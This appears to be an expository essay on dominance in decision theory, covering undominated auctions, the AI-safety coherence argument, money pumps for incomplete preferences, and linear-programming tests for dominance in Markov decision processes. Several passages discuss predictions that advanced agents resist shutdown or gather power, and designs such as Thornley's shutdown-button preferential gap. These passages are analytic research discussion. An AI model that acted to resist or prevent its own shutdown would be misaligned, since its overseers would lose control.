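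*Choosing How to Choose* (Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek, 2025) studies this problem for sets of probabilities. It examines whether a decision rule permits its own way of picking when the agent uses the rule to choose, in advance, a strategy covering many possible decisions. E-admissibility rules out any strategy that does not almost surely maximise expected payoff for a single probability function. Maximality also rules out such strategies when the agent has precise probabilities over the decisions it might face, and these cover a wide enough range of decisions. Both rules often forbid randomising among the options they leave open.

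Maximin fares worse. In a variant of Levi's first example, a fair coin decides which of the two bets the agent is offered, and the agent may refuse either one. Under maximin, the agent refuses whichever bet is offered, because it could lose 45. Before the toss, however, the plan of accepting whichever bet is offered has an expected payoff of 5 in both states, while refusing has a payoff of 0. Maximin therefore recommends accepting before the toss and refusing after it. Pettigrew and colleagues call such a rule self-undermining.

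Levi discusses a similar worry raised by Walley, in which an agent refuses both bets one after the other and misses a certain gain of 10. Levi answers that an agent that expects both offers should consider them together. This is sensible advice, and it amounts to comparing complete policies instead of separate acts. But it also pushes the agent towards settling on one probability function and using it everywhere. Pettigrew and colleagues ask how this would differ from an expected utility theory that lets each agent choose among several reasonable beliefs. The agent's planned choices would look the same, but its attitude would differ, since it need not think the chosen function more accurate than the others.

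### Undominated auctions

Dominance leaves many options open, but it can still correct the recommendations of other rules. Börgers and colleagues give results for sellers who know only the range of values that buyers may place on an object.

With a single buyer, dominance leaves the seller many policies to choose from. A way of selling the object is undominated exactly when it amounts to posting a price, fixed or random. Randomising between two prices is a hedge, because a buyer whose value lies between them will buy if the lower price is drawn but would never buy at a fixed price above that value.

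The answer changes when there are two or more bidders. In a second-price auction with a reserve price, the highest bidder wins if their bid is at least the reserve, and pays the second-highest bid or the reserve, whichever is larger. Börgers and colleagues prove that every such auction with a fixed reserve is undominated and every auction with a random reserve is dominated. As with A and B, mixing undominated options produces a dominated one. Several earlier papers had recommended random reserves because they maximise guaranteed revenue or minimise regret.

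The improvement comes entirely from ties, since the alteration changes nothing when the bidders' values differ. In the auction with the highest guaranteed revenue for two bidders, the reserve is at most *r* with probability 4*r*/3, for *r* up to 3/4. If both bidders value the object at 0.3, the seller sells it with probability 0.4 and earns 0.12 on average. The altered auction gives each bidder the object with probability 0.4, at a price of 0.3, and earns 0.24 on average. Bidders have no new reason to exaggerate, because someone who bid slightly more than 0.3 would win with probability 0.4 anyway. If the two bidders' chances would total more than 1, each gets a chance of 1/2 instead. When the reserve has finitely many possible values, the altered auction is undominated.

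How much this matters depends on whether ties are a real possibility. A seller who gives exact ties zero probability gains nothing on average. Börgers and colleagues discuss a stricter notion, strong dominance, which requires an improvement on a set of cases with positive length or area. Exact ties between two bidders form a line in the square of possible values, and a line has zero area, so the altered auction fails that test. When the seller knows only the range of values, they prefer ordinary dominance, because ignoring ties would require knowledge the seller lacks. If the bidders' values may be perfectly correlated, ties could even be certain.

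More knowledge can shrink the undominated set considerably. Suppose a seller with one buyer posts a fixed price *p* between 0 and 1, and knows that the probability that the buyer's value is below *p* is either *p* for every price or *p*² for every price. Expected revenue is either *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at *p* = 0.5, or *p*(1 − *p*²), which is highest at about 0.577. In both cases, any price below 0.5 earns less than a price of 0.5, and any price above 0.577 earns less than a price of 0.577, so only the prices from 0.5 to 0.577 remain. Randomising no longer helps, because both revenue formulas are concave in *p*. A fixed price equal to the average of two different prices therefore earns more in both cases than a random choice between them.

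Börgers and colleagues suggest first removing dominated policies, then choosing among the rest by some other criterion. *Bridging Utility Maximization and Regret Minimization* proves that when this criterion is minimax regret, removing weakly dominated strategies before or after applying it leaves the same set, provided that both stages treat mixtures in the same way.

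## The argument that undominated agents maximise expected utility

Writers on AI safety have used the link between undominated choice and expected payoff to predict how advanced artificial agents will behave. The coherence argument, as they call it, runs as follows:

- Unless one can represent an agent as maximising expected utility, the agent is liable to choose dominated policies.
- Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not choose dominated policies.
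- So one can represent sufficiently advanced artificial agents as maximising expected utility.

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems*, stated the argument in this form to reject its first premise. He notes that its defenders usually go on to predict that such agents will gather power and resist being shut down.

In this debate, a policy is dominated if another available policy is better in some respect that the agent cares about and worse in none. This is weak dominance, applied to respects instead of cases. The first premise is only that the agent would choose a dominated policy in some situation, which might never arise.

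### From consistent prices to expected utility

Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the best-known version of the argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He starts with someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom and mushroom to onion. This person pays a penny to swap mushroom for pineapple, then accepts free swaps to onion and back to mushroom. They end up with the slice they started with and a penny less. A series of trades like this, in which an agent willingly accepts each trade but loses money overall, is called a money pump.

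His next example is a hospital administrator who cares only about how many lives his budget saves. A liver transplant costs $1,000,000 and saves one life, while a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three. If he buys the transplant instead of ten machines, he saves one life instead of 30. An administrator who wastes nothing must therefore act as if he put one consistent price on a life, except for complications when an option is too large for his remaining budget. He need not have a price in mind. If he accepts everything below $500,000 per life and rejects everything above $600,000, and no option falls in between, then prices of $510,000 and $590,000 fit his choices equally well.

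In the Allais paradox, many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. No payoff function *u* makes both choices maximise expected utility. If *u*($0) = 0, the first choice requires *u*($1m) > 0.9*u*($5m), and halving both sides gives 0.5*u*($1m) > 0.45*u*($5m), which contradicts the second.

Yudkowsky turns this pattern into a money pump. A switch is initially set to the $1 million option, and a coin toss will decide whether the agent gets the selected option or nothing. Before the toss, the agent pays a penny to move the switch to the $5 million gamble, because it prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If it wins the toss, it pays another penny to move the switch back, because it prefers a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. If it had left the switch alone,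 it would have been two cents richer after winning the toss and one cent richer after losing it.

In a footnote, Yudkowsky presents these examples as intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist, not as proofs, and he names Wald's complete class theorem as the real argument for expected utility.

### What the cited theorems assume

EJT went through the theorems that defenders of the argument cite and found none that proves the first premise.

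| Result | Conclusion | Role of dominated choices |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem | Preferences over lotteries fit expected utility exactly when they satisfy four axioms | None |
| Savage's theorem and the Bolker–Jeffrey theorem | Similar, from other sets of axioms | None |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | None |
| Dutch book arguments | Beliefs that break the rules of probability expose an agent to bets with a sure loss | Central, but the conclusion concerns beliefs and not preferences |
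| Complete class theorem | An undominated policy is best for some belief | Central, but the theorem assumes complete preferences |

Some readers objected that these are plainly theorems about coherent agents, despite the essay's title. EJT replied that he had taken his definition from the work he was criticising, which describes coherence theorems as linking a failure to maximise expected utility to dominated choices. The last row of the table matters more than this dispute over terminology.

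For a finite problem with known payoffs, the complete class theorem is enough for the first premise, but it supplies only the belief and takes the payoffs as given. EJT objects that an agent with incomplete preferences has no single payoff function. Without one, the proof has no lists of payoffs to separate with a hyperplane.

EJT calls the failure to compare two options a preferential gap, and contrasts it with indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer either pot if a dollar is added to it. Someone who can't compare a Fabergé egg with a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to compare them if a dollar is added to the egg. An agent that always picks something may still have incomplete preferences, because it may pick arbitrarily.

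The robot's owners have such a gap between A and B if they have no settled view of *c*. Let A− be A with one delivery fewer, which leaves 9 deliveries and 3 breakages. A is better than B when *c* is below 2, and A− is better than B when *c* is below 5/3. Both thresholds lie inside the owners' range for *c*, so the owners cannot rank either A or A− against B, although they prefer A to A−.

### A set of payoff functions restores the separation

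EJT is right about the complete class theorem as it is usually stated. But a proof by separation can still work without completeness if the agent's preferences keep the other standard properties. *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau, 2006) removes completeness from Anscombe and Aumann's axioms, a standard foundation for expected utility when the state is unknown. The remaining axioms give a convex set of state-dependent expected utilities, at least one of which combines a single belief with a single payoff function. An agent that satisfies these axioms has many lists of payoffs for each policy instead of none.

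Carroll's theorem for incomplete preferences then applies when the chances are known. If the agent can choose mixtures and its preferences satisfy independence and continuity, its undominated policy in a finite problem is best for some completion of those preferences. A completion is a payoff function that keeps every strict preference and fills the gaps. For instance, an undecided robot that follows D does what a robot with *c* = 2 would do.

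So for one finite problem with known chances, something close to the first premise is true even of agents with incomplete preferences. But it is true only of the policy the agent follows in that problem, and the completion of the agent's preferences may change from one problem to the next.

Let A+ be a version of A with one more delivery. Suppose the robot picks B over A+ on Monday and A over B on Tuesday. Monday's choice is best only if *c* is at least 7/3, and Tuesday's only if *c* is at most 2. Neither choice is dominated among that day's options, but no single value of *c* makes both best.

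If the robot knew about both menus in advance, these choices would be a mistake. Together they give 14 deliveries and 3 breakages, while A+ on Monday and B on Tuesday would have given 15 deliveries and the same 3 breakages. A robot that treats the two days as one problem will avoid this loss, and by Carroll's theorem its plan for both days will fit a single *c*. If Tuesday's menu comes as a surprise, the robot may still avoid the loss it can now foresee, but it did not have to settle on a value of *c* on Monday.

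The result also depends on its other conditions. If the robot cannot randomise, it may choose C from the menu A, B, C, even though C is never best. If the chances are unknown as well as the payoffs, an undominated policy may not be best for any combination of a belief and a single payoff function, as the five policies for the occupied or empty building showed. This is consistent with Nau's theorem, which guarantees only that some belief–payoff pair in the set supports the policy, and the payoffs in that pair may be state-dependent. The guessing game, which has infinitely many states, is another exception.

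### Two money pumps for incomplete preferences

Defenders of the coherence argument can try to establish completeness first and then apply the complete class theorem. They argue that an agent with no preference between two goods won't object to swapping one for the other, and that a trader can exploit this willingness.

EJT takes the standard example from the philosophers Ruth Chang and Johan Gustafsson. The robot has A and can swap it for B, and then swap B for A−. It doesn't prefer A to B, so it may make the first swap, and it doesn't prefer B to A−, so it may make the second. If it makes both, it ends up with A−, though it could have kept A. This is a single-souring pump, because the agent ends with a soured version of what it had.

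The robot can avoid this loss, since its preferences also allow it to refuse either swap. EJT proposes that the agent never choose an option that is strictly worse, by its own preferences, than one it has already turned down. Under this rule, a robot that has given up A for B will keep B.

He argues that this rule never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can reason backwards from later choices to earlier ones. Suppose the agent turned down A and must now choose between B and a third option, E. The rule would make it act against its preferences only if it ruled out B as worse than A and left the agent with E, when E is worse than B. But then, by transitivity, E would also be worse than A. Both options would be worse than A, so an agent that foresaw this would have kept A.

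Gustafsson's 2022 book on money pumps contains a stronger version, in which the agent's preferences force it into the loss. It rests on a principle he calls decision-tree separability, that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach. On this view, the robot's having once had A cannot count against choosing A− now. EJT replies that Gustafsson is asking what rationality requires, whereas the coherence argument is a prediction. Predicting that advanced agents will have complete preferences requires assuming that they will ignore the options they have turned down, and an agent with a good reason to remember those options may not ignore them. EJT adds that Gustafsson's pumps for the other three von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms all assume completeness, so they can't be used against an agent with incomplete preferences.

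Reversing the trades gives a single-sweetening pump. The robot starts with A− and can swap it for B, then swap B for A. John Wentworth proposed that an agent with incomplete preferences should trade only for something it strictly prefers. This rule protects the agent in the souring pump, but EJT points out that it fails in the sweetening one. The robot refuses B because it doesn't prefer B to A−, so it never gets the chance to take A.

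### Completing preferences by contract

Wentworth later changed his mind and argued, with David Lorell, that incomplete preferences do lead to dominated choices. They compare an agent with incomplete preferences to a committee whose members each have a payoff function and a veto. The members can all gain by agreeing in advance to give up some of their vetoes, and this agreement makes the committee's preferences more complete.

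The two departments that share the robot illustrate this. The mailroom has *c* = 1.1 and ranks A, A−, B. The laboratory has *c* = 3.5 and ranks B, A, A−. Suppose the robot starts with A− a quarter of the time and can swap it for B. The rest of the time it starts with B and can swap it for A. The mailroom vetoes the swap from A− to B, and the laboratory vetoes the swap from B to A. The robot therefore ends with A− a quarter of the time and B three quarters of the time.

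Now let the mailroom drop its veto completely, and let the laboratory drop its veto with probability 1/3.

| Final policy | With both vetoes | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| A− | 25% | 0% |
| B | 75% | 75% |
| A | 0% | 25% |

The contract turns every A− into an A and leaves the share of B unchanged, so both departments gain a quarter of a delivery per shift on average. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with gaps of this kind have an incentive to fill them, and that the process stops only when the agent maximises a utility function.

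However, the loss in this example comes from the vetoes, not from incompleteness alone. Refusing both swaps is the best plan only if A− is at least as good as B, which requires *c* to be at most 5/3, and B is at least as good as A, which requires *c* to be at least 2. No value of *c* meets both conditions, so Carroll's theorem implies that some mixture of plans dominates refusing both swaps. The contract is such a mixture. An agent that compares complete plans would reject the dominated plan from the start, without bargaining.

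Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the committee in their model, oddly, looks ahead when it signs the contract but not when it trades. They suggest that a designer or a training process might look ahead instead and complete a short-sighted agent's preferences. This is plausible where someone knows which trades are likely, but completing the preferences does not always help. Suppose that a short-sighted agent must choose between A and B. In one of two equally likely situations, choosing B would later lead to an improved A, and in the other, choosing A would later lead to an improved B. If the agent chooses A with probability *p*, it misses the improvement with probability 0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*), which is one half whatever *p* is, so a designer gains nothing by making the agent always prefer A.

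### Planning with gaps

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) gives rules that let an agent keep gaps in its preferences and still avoid both pumps. He calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss. He calls it opportunistic, which is a stricter condition, if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain.

His main rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies to whole plans. At each decision, the agent first finds the plans that its preferences now make acceptable. It then discards any that was strictly worse than a plan available earlier, and picks freely among the rest. In the souring pump, a robot that has swapped A for B finds both B and A− acceptable, but it discards A− because getting A− was worse than keeping A. In the sweetening pump, it sees at the start that keeping A− is worse than the plan that ends with A, so it accepts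 the swap to B.

Petersen proves that this is enough for opportunism when the agent is certain of the consequences of its choices, even if it plans afresh at every step. The same holds under uncertainty if the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. That condition is unnecessary if the agent also reasons backwards from its later choices. The preferences need not be transitive, as long as they contain no cycle in which every option is at least as good as the next and one is strictly better.

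An agent might still lose the gaps in its preferences through repeated choice, which Petersen calls trammelling. He answers with the example of a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking, we can predict where it will end up, but it did not prefer that option when it set out. If options appear that the agent had not foreseen, its earlier choices can narrow what it may do later, but Petersen proves a limit on this. Suppose the options fall into groups, and the agent can compare any two options in the same group but no two from different groups. If the problem involves no chance events, the agent's choice remains arbitrary between at least as many options as there are groups. For example, A and A− form one group and B forms another, so the agent may still choose either A or B.

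One critic replied that the rule only moves the trammelling to the beginning, since after choosing a plan the agent acts as if its preferences were complete. Carroll's theorem supports the critic for finite problems with known chances, because the chosen plan is best for some single *c*. Petersen answers that several plans were acceptable beforehand, and the agent might choose another if it faced the same problem again. Both are right, so one can treat the agent as having a definite *c* when predicting the rest of a plan already under way, but can't rely on that value to predict what it will do in a new problem.

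The difference matters in practice for Thornley's proposal to build agents with a preferential gap between being shut down earlier and later, so that they have no reason to interfere with a shutdown button. The critic worried that an agent could choose and carry out a plan that includes pressing the button or preventing anyone from pressing it. Petersen agreed that having several acceptable plans does not make an agent safe to shut down, and said that Thornley's proposal needs the further conditions it places on how the agent chooses.

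### Agents that violate independence or continuity

The independence axiom is disputed as well as completeness. *On The Independence Axiom* (2026) argues that independence is sufficient but not necessary for avoiding money pumps. The essay starts from Peter Hammond's 1988 result that an agent must satisfy independence if it always carries out its plans and its choice at each point depends only on what is still possible. The second condition resembles Gustafsson's separability principle, and an agent that gives it up need not satisfy independence.

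In Yudkowsky's version of the Allais paradox, such an agent pays one penny to move the switch to the $5 million gamble and then leaves it there, even after a lucky toss, because that was its plan. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this resolute choice. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would later pay to move the switch back, so it never moves the switch and pays nothing.

Of the two escapes, resolute choice is the better reply to the coherence argument. The essay concedes that the sophisticated agent may settle for a plan that looks dominated from the start, because it can't trust itself to carry out a better one. Only the resolute agent avoids both this loss and the pump. Its choice in any one finite problem can also fit expected utility. For example, ignoring the penny, moving the switch and leaving it there maximises expected utility if the utility of $5 million is more than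 10/9 that of $1 million. If the same agent prefers the certain $1 million when it faces that choice alone, no single payoff function fits both choices, as with the robot's choices on Monday and Tuesday.

Continuity can fail in a similar way. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) propose that an instruction to shut down should take absolute priority over an agent's task. No ordinary payoff function can express this, because a large enough gain on the task could outweigh any finite weight on obedience. Yet the agent need not choose anything dominated. Among the policies that obey best, it picks the one that does its task best. In a single finite problem, a large enough finite weight on obedience reproduces its choice, but no one weight works for every problem.

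### Would capable agents avoid dominated policies?

The second premise has had less attention but is also open to doubt. Yudkowsky himself says that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation. He replies that people may be unable to detect a powerful machine's mistakes, and that it would then make sense for them to treat its preferences as coherent. This is reasonable advice about prediction, but it concerns whether observers can detect mistakes, not whether the machine makes them. Anyone can check whether a mixture dominates the chosen policy when there are only ten policies, but in a complicated environment, failing to find a better policy is weak evidence that none exists.

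Ignorance can also lead a capable agent to a dominated result. A robot that holds A− and doesn't know that B will lead to A may reasonably refuse to swap A− for B. EJT says that such a loss need not mean the agent's preferences are defective, and Petersen notes that an agent with complete preferences can make the same mistake. The premise is therefore credible only for policies that the agent could have foreseen would be dominated.

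Another objection is that the damaging situations may never occur. One of EJT's critics noted that a very powerful system could satisfy the axioms everywhere except in one trivial matter that never comes up. No utility function would represent its preferences, but it would behave almost like a system that had one. Although this makes the coherence argument's literal conclusion easier to refute, it also makes the practical implications harder to dismiss. But an agent with many gaps in its preferences could behave very differently from any expected-utility maximiser, and EJT's rule would still protect it.

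An agent that maximises expected utility can also make dominated choices in some settings. *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* uses its result about ties to challenge the assumption that such agents always avoid them, which it describes as a common defence of expected utility.

### As-if representations and actual decisions

Even if both premises are true and the conclusion follows, it is still a claim about how one can describe the agent. An agent whose policy fits a belief and a payoff function need not calculate with either, just as Yudkowsky's hospital administrator need never think of a price for a life.

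It is also easy to describe an agent as maximising expected payoff. We can describe a rock as indifferent between all outcomes, and therefore as maximising a constant payoff function. An agent that pays to trade in a circle maximises expected payoff if the payoff function rewards trading in circles. The coherence argument has force only if we limit what the agent may care about, for example to deliveries and breakages, and that limit has to come from outside the argument. Predicting that an agent will seek power requires further assumptions, because the prediction depends on which payoff function fits.

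The advice to avoid dominated policies gives an agent little help in deciding what to do. The robot's owners could keep the whole range of *c*, remove the dominated plans with Petersen's rule, and use maximin to choose among the rest, in which case they would follow B. They could also decide that *c* is 2 and follow D. Neither policy is dominated, so anyone who thinks one procedure is more rational needs a reason other than dominance, such as the evidence for a particular value of *c* or the simplicity of using a single value. If the owners use a separate rule to choose among acceptable plans, they must check each new plan against the ones they have given up. Otherwise they could swap A for B today and B for A− tomorrow, with a respectable reason each time.

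The gap between descriptions and actual preferences also matters for training. Developers often train language models on choices between two answers, and the person choosing usually can't say that the answers are incomparable. Benavoli and colleagues prove that when people must choose between incomparable options, their choices will look irrational in the data a system learns from, since they may choose differently when they see the same pair again. If the system assumes that preferences are complete, it will treat these reversals as errors. It could then learn a definite trade-off, like a single value of *c*, from people who have no such trade-off.

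## Testing for dominance when the environment can be modelled

Someone who knows what every policy on a menu does can check by computer whether a mixture dominates one of them, even without knowing the exact payoffs. The check is a linear program, a problem of finding the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum subject to linear inequalities. Standard software solves large linear programs quickly.

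### A linear program for the robot

The program compares policies only at the corners of the plausible set, which for the robot are *c* = 1 and *c* = 4. The owners rule out these exact values, but checking them is enough because payoffs are linear in *c*.

Let *x* be the policy under test. The program chooses a probability *p*(*y*) for each rival *y* so as to make the smallest lead over *x*, written *m*, as large as possible:

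maximise *m*, subject to Σ *p*(*y*)[*u*(*y*, *k*) − *u*(*x*, *k*)] ≥ *m* at every corner *k*.

The sum runs over the rivals, and the probabilities add up to 1. The rivals do not include *x* itself. If they did, *x* would always tie with itself and *m* could never fall below 0.

| Lead | At *c* = 1 | At *c* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A over C | 2.6 | −1.6 |
| B over C | −0.4 | 4.4 |
| A over D | 0.5 | −4 |
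| B over D | −2.5 | 2 |

When we test C against A and B, the program returns the dominating mixture we already found, which picks A with probability 8/15 and beats C by 1.2 at both corners.

To test D against the same rivals, let *p* be the probability of A in a mixture of A and B. The mixture's lead over D is 3*p* − 2.5 at *c* = 1 and 2 − 6*p* at *c* = 4. The worst-case lead is highest at *p* = 1/2, where the lead is −1 at both corners, so no mixture of A and B dominates D. Adding C to the rivals makes no difference, because C is worse than D at every *c*.

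### A short proof either way

Every linear program has a dual, a second program with the same best value. Here the dual puts weights on the corners instead of the rivals, and minimises the largest average lead that any rival has under those weights.

In both of the robot's tests, the dual puts weight 2/3 on *c* = 1 and 1/3 on *c* = 4. Averaging the payoffs at the two corners with these weights gives the payoffs at *c* = 2. D's payoff at *c* = 2 is 1 higher than both A's and B's, so no mixture of A and B can dominate D.

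The test therefore produces a short proof whether or not *x* is dominated. If *x* is dominated, the proof is a mixture, which readers can check by computing its lead over *x* at each corner. Otherwise, the proof is a payoff function for which *x* is best, which they can check by comparing *x* with each rival under that function. Readers can do either check without trusting the software that found the answer.

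A best value of exactly 0 does not settle whether *x* is dominated. Suppose the owners can choose only between B and the policy with 5 deliveries and 1 breakage. B's lead is *c* − 1, which is 0 at one corner and 3 at the other, so the program returns 0 even though B is better at every *c* the owners allow. A second program settles such cases by maximising the sum of the leads over all corners while keeping every lead non-negative. If the largest sum is positive, the mixture that achieves it is better everywhere inside the plausible set, and if it is 0, *x* is undominated.

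The size of *m* depends on the unit the owners count in, so it doesn't measure how good a policy is. If they count in breakages instead of deliveries, D's result changes from −1 to −0.5, but D still passes because the sign is the same.

Plausible sets can have too many corners to list. If ten payoffs each lie in a known interval, 20 inequalities describe the set, but it has 1,024 corners. The dual avoids the list by searching the payoff functions that satisfy the 20 inequalities for one that minimises the largest lead any rival has over *x*. The software also reports how much each rival constrains the answer, and these numbers are the probabilities the best mixture assigns to the rivals.

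### Policies that act over time

The program described so far needs a row for each policy, which is impractical when a policy covers many situations. A robot with three possible actions at each of 20 locations has 3²⁰ deterministic policies, about 3.5 billion.

The standard model of such a problem is a finite Markov decision process, which has finitely many states and actions. A "state" here is the agent's situation at one step, such as its location, not an unknown fact about the world. The probability of moving to each next state depends only on the current state and action. The process also has a starting distribution over states, a reward *r*(*s*, *a*) for taking action *a* in state *s*, and a discount factor γ below 1, so a reward *t* steps ahead counts γ^*t* times as much as one now. A stationary policy gives each action a fixed probability in each state.

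A policy's visit vector, also called its occupancy measure, has one entry for each pair of a state and an action:

*f*(*s*, *a*) = Σ γ^*t* · P(the agent is in *s* and takes *a* at step *t*), summed over all steps *t*.

Expected total reward is the sum of *r*(*s*, *a*)*f*(*s*, *a*) over all pairs, so it is linear in the visit vector. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) builds its results on this fact.

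In a constructed example, a robot is either in service or in repair. When in service, it can work fast or carefully. Working fast sends it to repair half the time, and working carefully never does. After one step in repair, it returns to service. The robot starts in service, and γ is 1/2.

| Policy | Fast steps | Careful steps | Repair steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 1.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Always careful | 0 | 2 | 0 |

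Each row adds up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, which is 2.

The visit vectors of all policies form a polytope, a bounded shape with finitely many flat faces. No entry can be negative, and the visits to each state have to balance:

Σ *f*(*s*, *a*) over *a* = β(*s*) + γ Σ P(*s* | *s*′, *a*′)*f*(*s*′, *a*′) over *s*′ and *a*′,

where β(*s*) is the chance of starting in *s*. The left side counts visits to *s*, and the right side counts starts there plus discounted arrivals from elsewhere. These are finitely many linear conditions. Any vector that satisfies them belongs to some policy, which one recovers by dividing *f*(*s*, *a*) by the total visits to *s*. If a policy never reaches *s*, its behaviour there does not matter.

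With 20 locations and three actions, the program now needs 60 numbers instead of 3.5 billion probabilities.

### Carroll's lemma for reward functions

Carroll's Lemma 5 applies directly to this polytope. Let *V* be the set of visit vectors, *v*₀ the vector of the policy under test and *U* a convex, relatively open set of plausible reward functions. If no policy strictly dominates the one under test, then for every *v* in *V* there is some *u* in *U* with *u* · (*v* − *v*₀) ≤ 0. By the lemma, a single *u* in *U* then satisfies this inequality for every *v*. An undominated policy in a known finite process is therefore optimal for some plausible reward function.

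The short proofs carry over too. To show that a policy is optimal for a reward function, one gives a number *W*(*s*) for each state and checks that

*W*(*s*) ≥ *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*)*W*(*s*′)

for every state and action, with equality wherever the policy takes that action with positive probability. Suppose a fast step earns 2, a careful step earns 1 and a step in repair costs *b*, which the owners know only to be between 1 and 4. For *b* = 3, let *W* be 2 in service and −2 in repair. A fast step is then worth 2 + ½(½ · 2 − ½ · 2) = 2, and a careful one is worth 1 + ½ · 2 = 2. Repair is worth −3 + ½ · 2 = −2. All the conditions hold with equality, so every policy is optimal at *b* = 3 and none is dominated.

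The reward function and the numbers *W*(*s*) can be unknowns in the same linear program. The program minimises the policy's shortfall, the difference between the best achievable reward and the policy's own. The shortfall can't be negative, because the policy is one of those available. A positive minimum means the policy is strictly dominated. A minimum of 0 that occurs only at the edge of the plausible set requires the same extra check as before. Before running the test, the owners should make sure the set contains no reward function under which all policies tie, since every policy would then pass.

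### One draw or many

An agent can randomise by drawing a policy at the start and keeping to it, or by randomising afresh at each step. Skalse and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent in a hallway. If it draws once between "always go left" and "always go right", it keeps moving in one direction, whereas if it tosses a coin at every step, it wanders back and forth.

But a stationary policy can reproduce the average visits that result from drawing a policy at the start, if it uses the right probabilities in each state. In the hallway, the agent tosses a coin at its starting point, then goes left whenever it is to the left of that point and right whenever it is to the right. In the repair example, a fair draw between the two policies gives an average of 0.8 fast steps, 1 careful step and 0.2 repair steps. A robot that works fast with probability 4/9 whenever it is in service has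 the same averages. With probability 1/2, it would average 0.89 fast steps.

Levi objected that real menus rarely contain every mixture, but a menu of all stationary policies in a known process contains a policy equivalent to each mixture, and the robot needn't remember or stick to an earlier random draw. The two are equivalent only in expected reward, so owners who also care how much results vary from shift to shift may prefer one form of randomising to the other.

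The lemma does not cover menus that exclude randomised policies. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026), for example, considers only policies that pick one action in each state. On such a menu, a policy can be undominated without being optimal for any reward function. This happens with C when the robot has no coin and its only other options are A and B.

### When the process is uncertain too

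All this depends on knowing how the process behaves. As *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out, a policy's value is linear in the reward function but not in the transition probabilities. Averaging two models of the process therefore does not average the policy's values. Suppose the robot always works fast and earns 1 for each fast step. Its total is 2 if fast work never sends it to repair and 4/3 if it always does. If fast work sends it to repair half the time, its total is 1.6, which is less than the average of those two totals, 5/3.

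If the reward function is known and a few models are possible, the owners can treat the choice of model as an unknown state of the world. Expected reward is linear in a belief about which model is true, so the earlier theorems still help. But the two kinds of randomising are no longer equivalent. The stepwise probability that matches a fair draw is 4/9 if fast work leads to repair half the time and 2/5 if it always does, so a robot that doesn't know which is true can't match the draw in both cases with one fixed probability. It may also do better by remembering what has happened, since breakdowns are evidence about the model.

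Uncertainty about both rewards and transitions is harder to handle. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives a hardness result for this case and concludes that the main difficulty can be that the set of possibilities is non-convex. Non-convexity was also the obstacle when neither the belief nor the payoff function was known.

### How many policies survive

Testing one policy takes one linear program, but listing every policy that could be optimal can take far longer. Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, study this problem for a plausible set described by linear inequalities. They use "nondominated" for a policy that is optimal for some reward function in the set, which is called "potentially optimal" here.

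Regan and Boutilier's algorithm, πWitness, starts with a list containing one policy that is optimal for some reward function. For each policy on the list, it tries every change to a single action and uses a linear program to look for a reward function under which the changed policy beats every policy on the list. When it finds such a reward function, it computes an optimal policy for it and adds that policy to the list. Regan and Boutilier prove that if the list is incomplete, at least one of these single-action changes will lead to a new policy. The running time is polynomial in the size of the process and the length of the final list.

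The list can be very long. They generated random processes with 64 states, 20 for each number of unknowns in the reward function.

| Unknown numbers in the reward function | Average number of potentially optimal policies | Average running time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

The number of states mattered much less than the number of unknowns. With four unknowns, going from 4 states to 64 raised the average only from about 3.5 policies to 11. The random processes varied widely, with standard deviations almost as large as the averages in most rows, and computers have become faster since 2010. The growth with the number of unknowns is therefore a more lasting result than the exact figures, and it suggests that owners can shorten the list most by leaving fewer separate trade-offs open.

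Later algorithms reduce the work for each policy but still have to produce the whole list. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) makes the running time linear in the number of potentially optimal policies. In *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) consider an agent with several objectives and no fixed weights for them. The Pareto front consists of the policies that are Pareto efficient when objectives take the place of people. The possible returns form a polytope whose corners come from policies that don't randomise. Li and colleagues show that, except in a negligible set of processes, the policies at neighbouring corners differ by one action in one state. Their algorithm solves the process once and then moves from each corner on the front to its neighbours. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective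 Markov Decision Processes* (2026) finds a similar structure for long-run averages. An agent can reach any point on the edge between two neighbouring corners by randomising in at most one state, so the robot could carry out a mixture of neighbouring policies without an initial draw.

Owners who want a single robust choice may not need the full list. Regan and Boutilier use the list to compute the policy with the smallest maximum regret, and a partial list often does nearly as well. With 256 states and six unknowns, the first 500 policies brought the error in minimax regret below 2%, and finding them took under two hours on average. Their later paper, *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, says that the number of policies on the full list is generally large enough to undermine the method. In that paper, they add and remove policies as a user answers questions about the reward.

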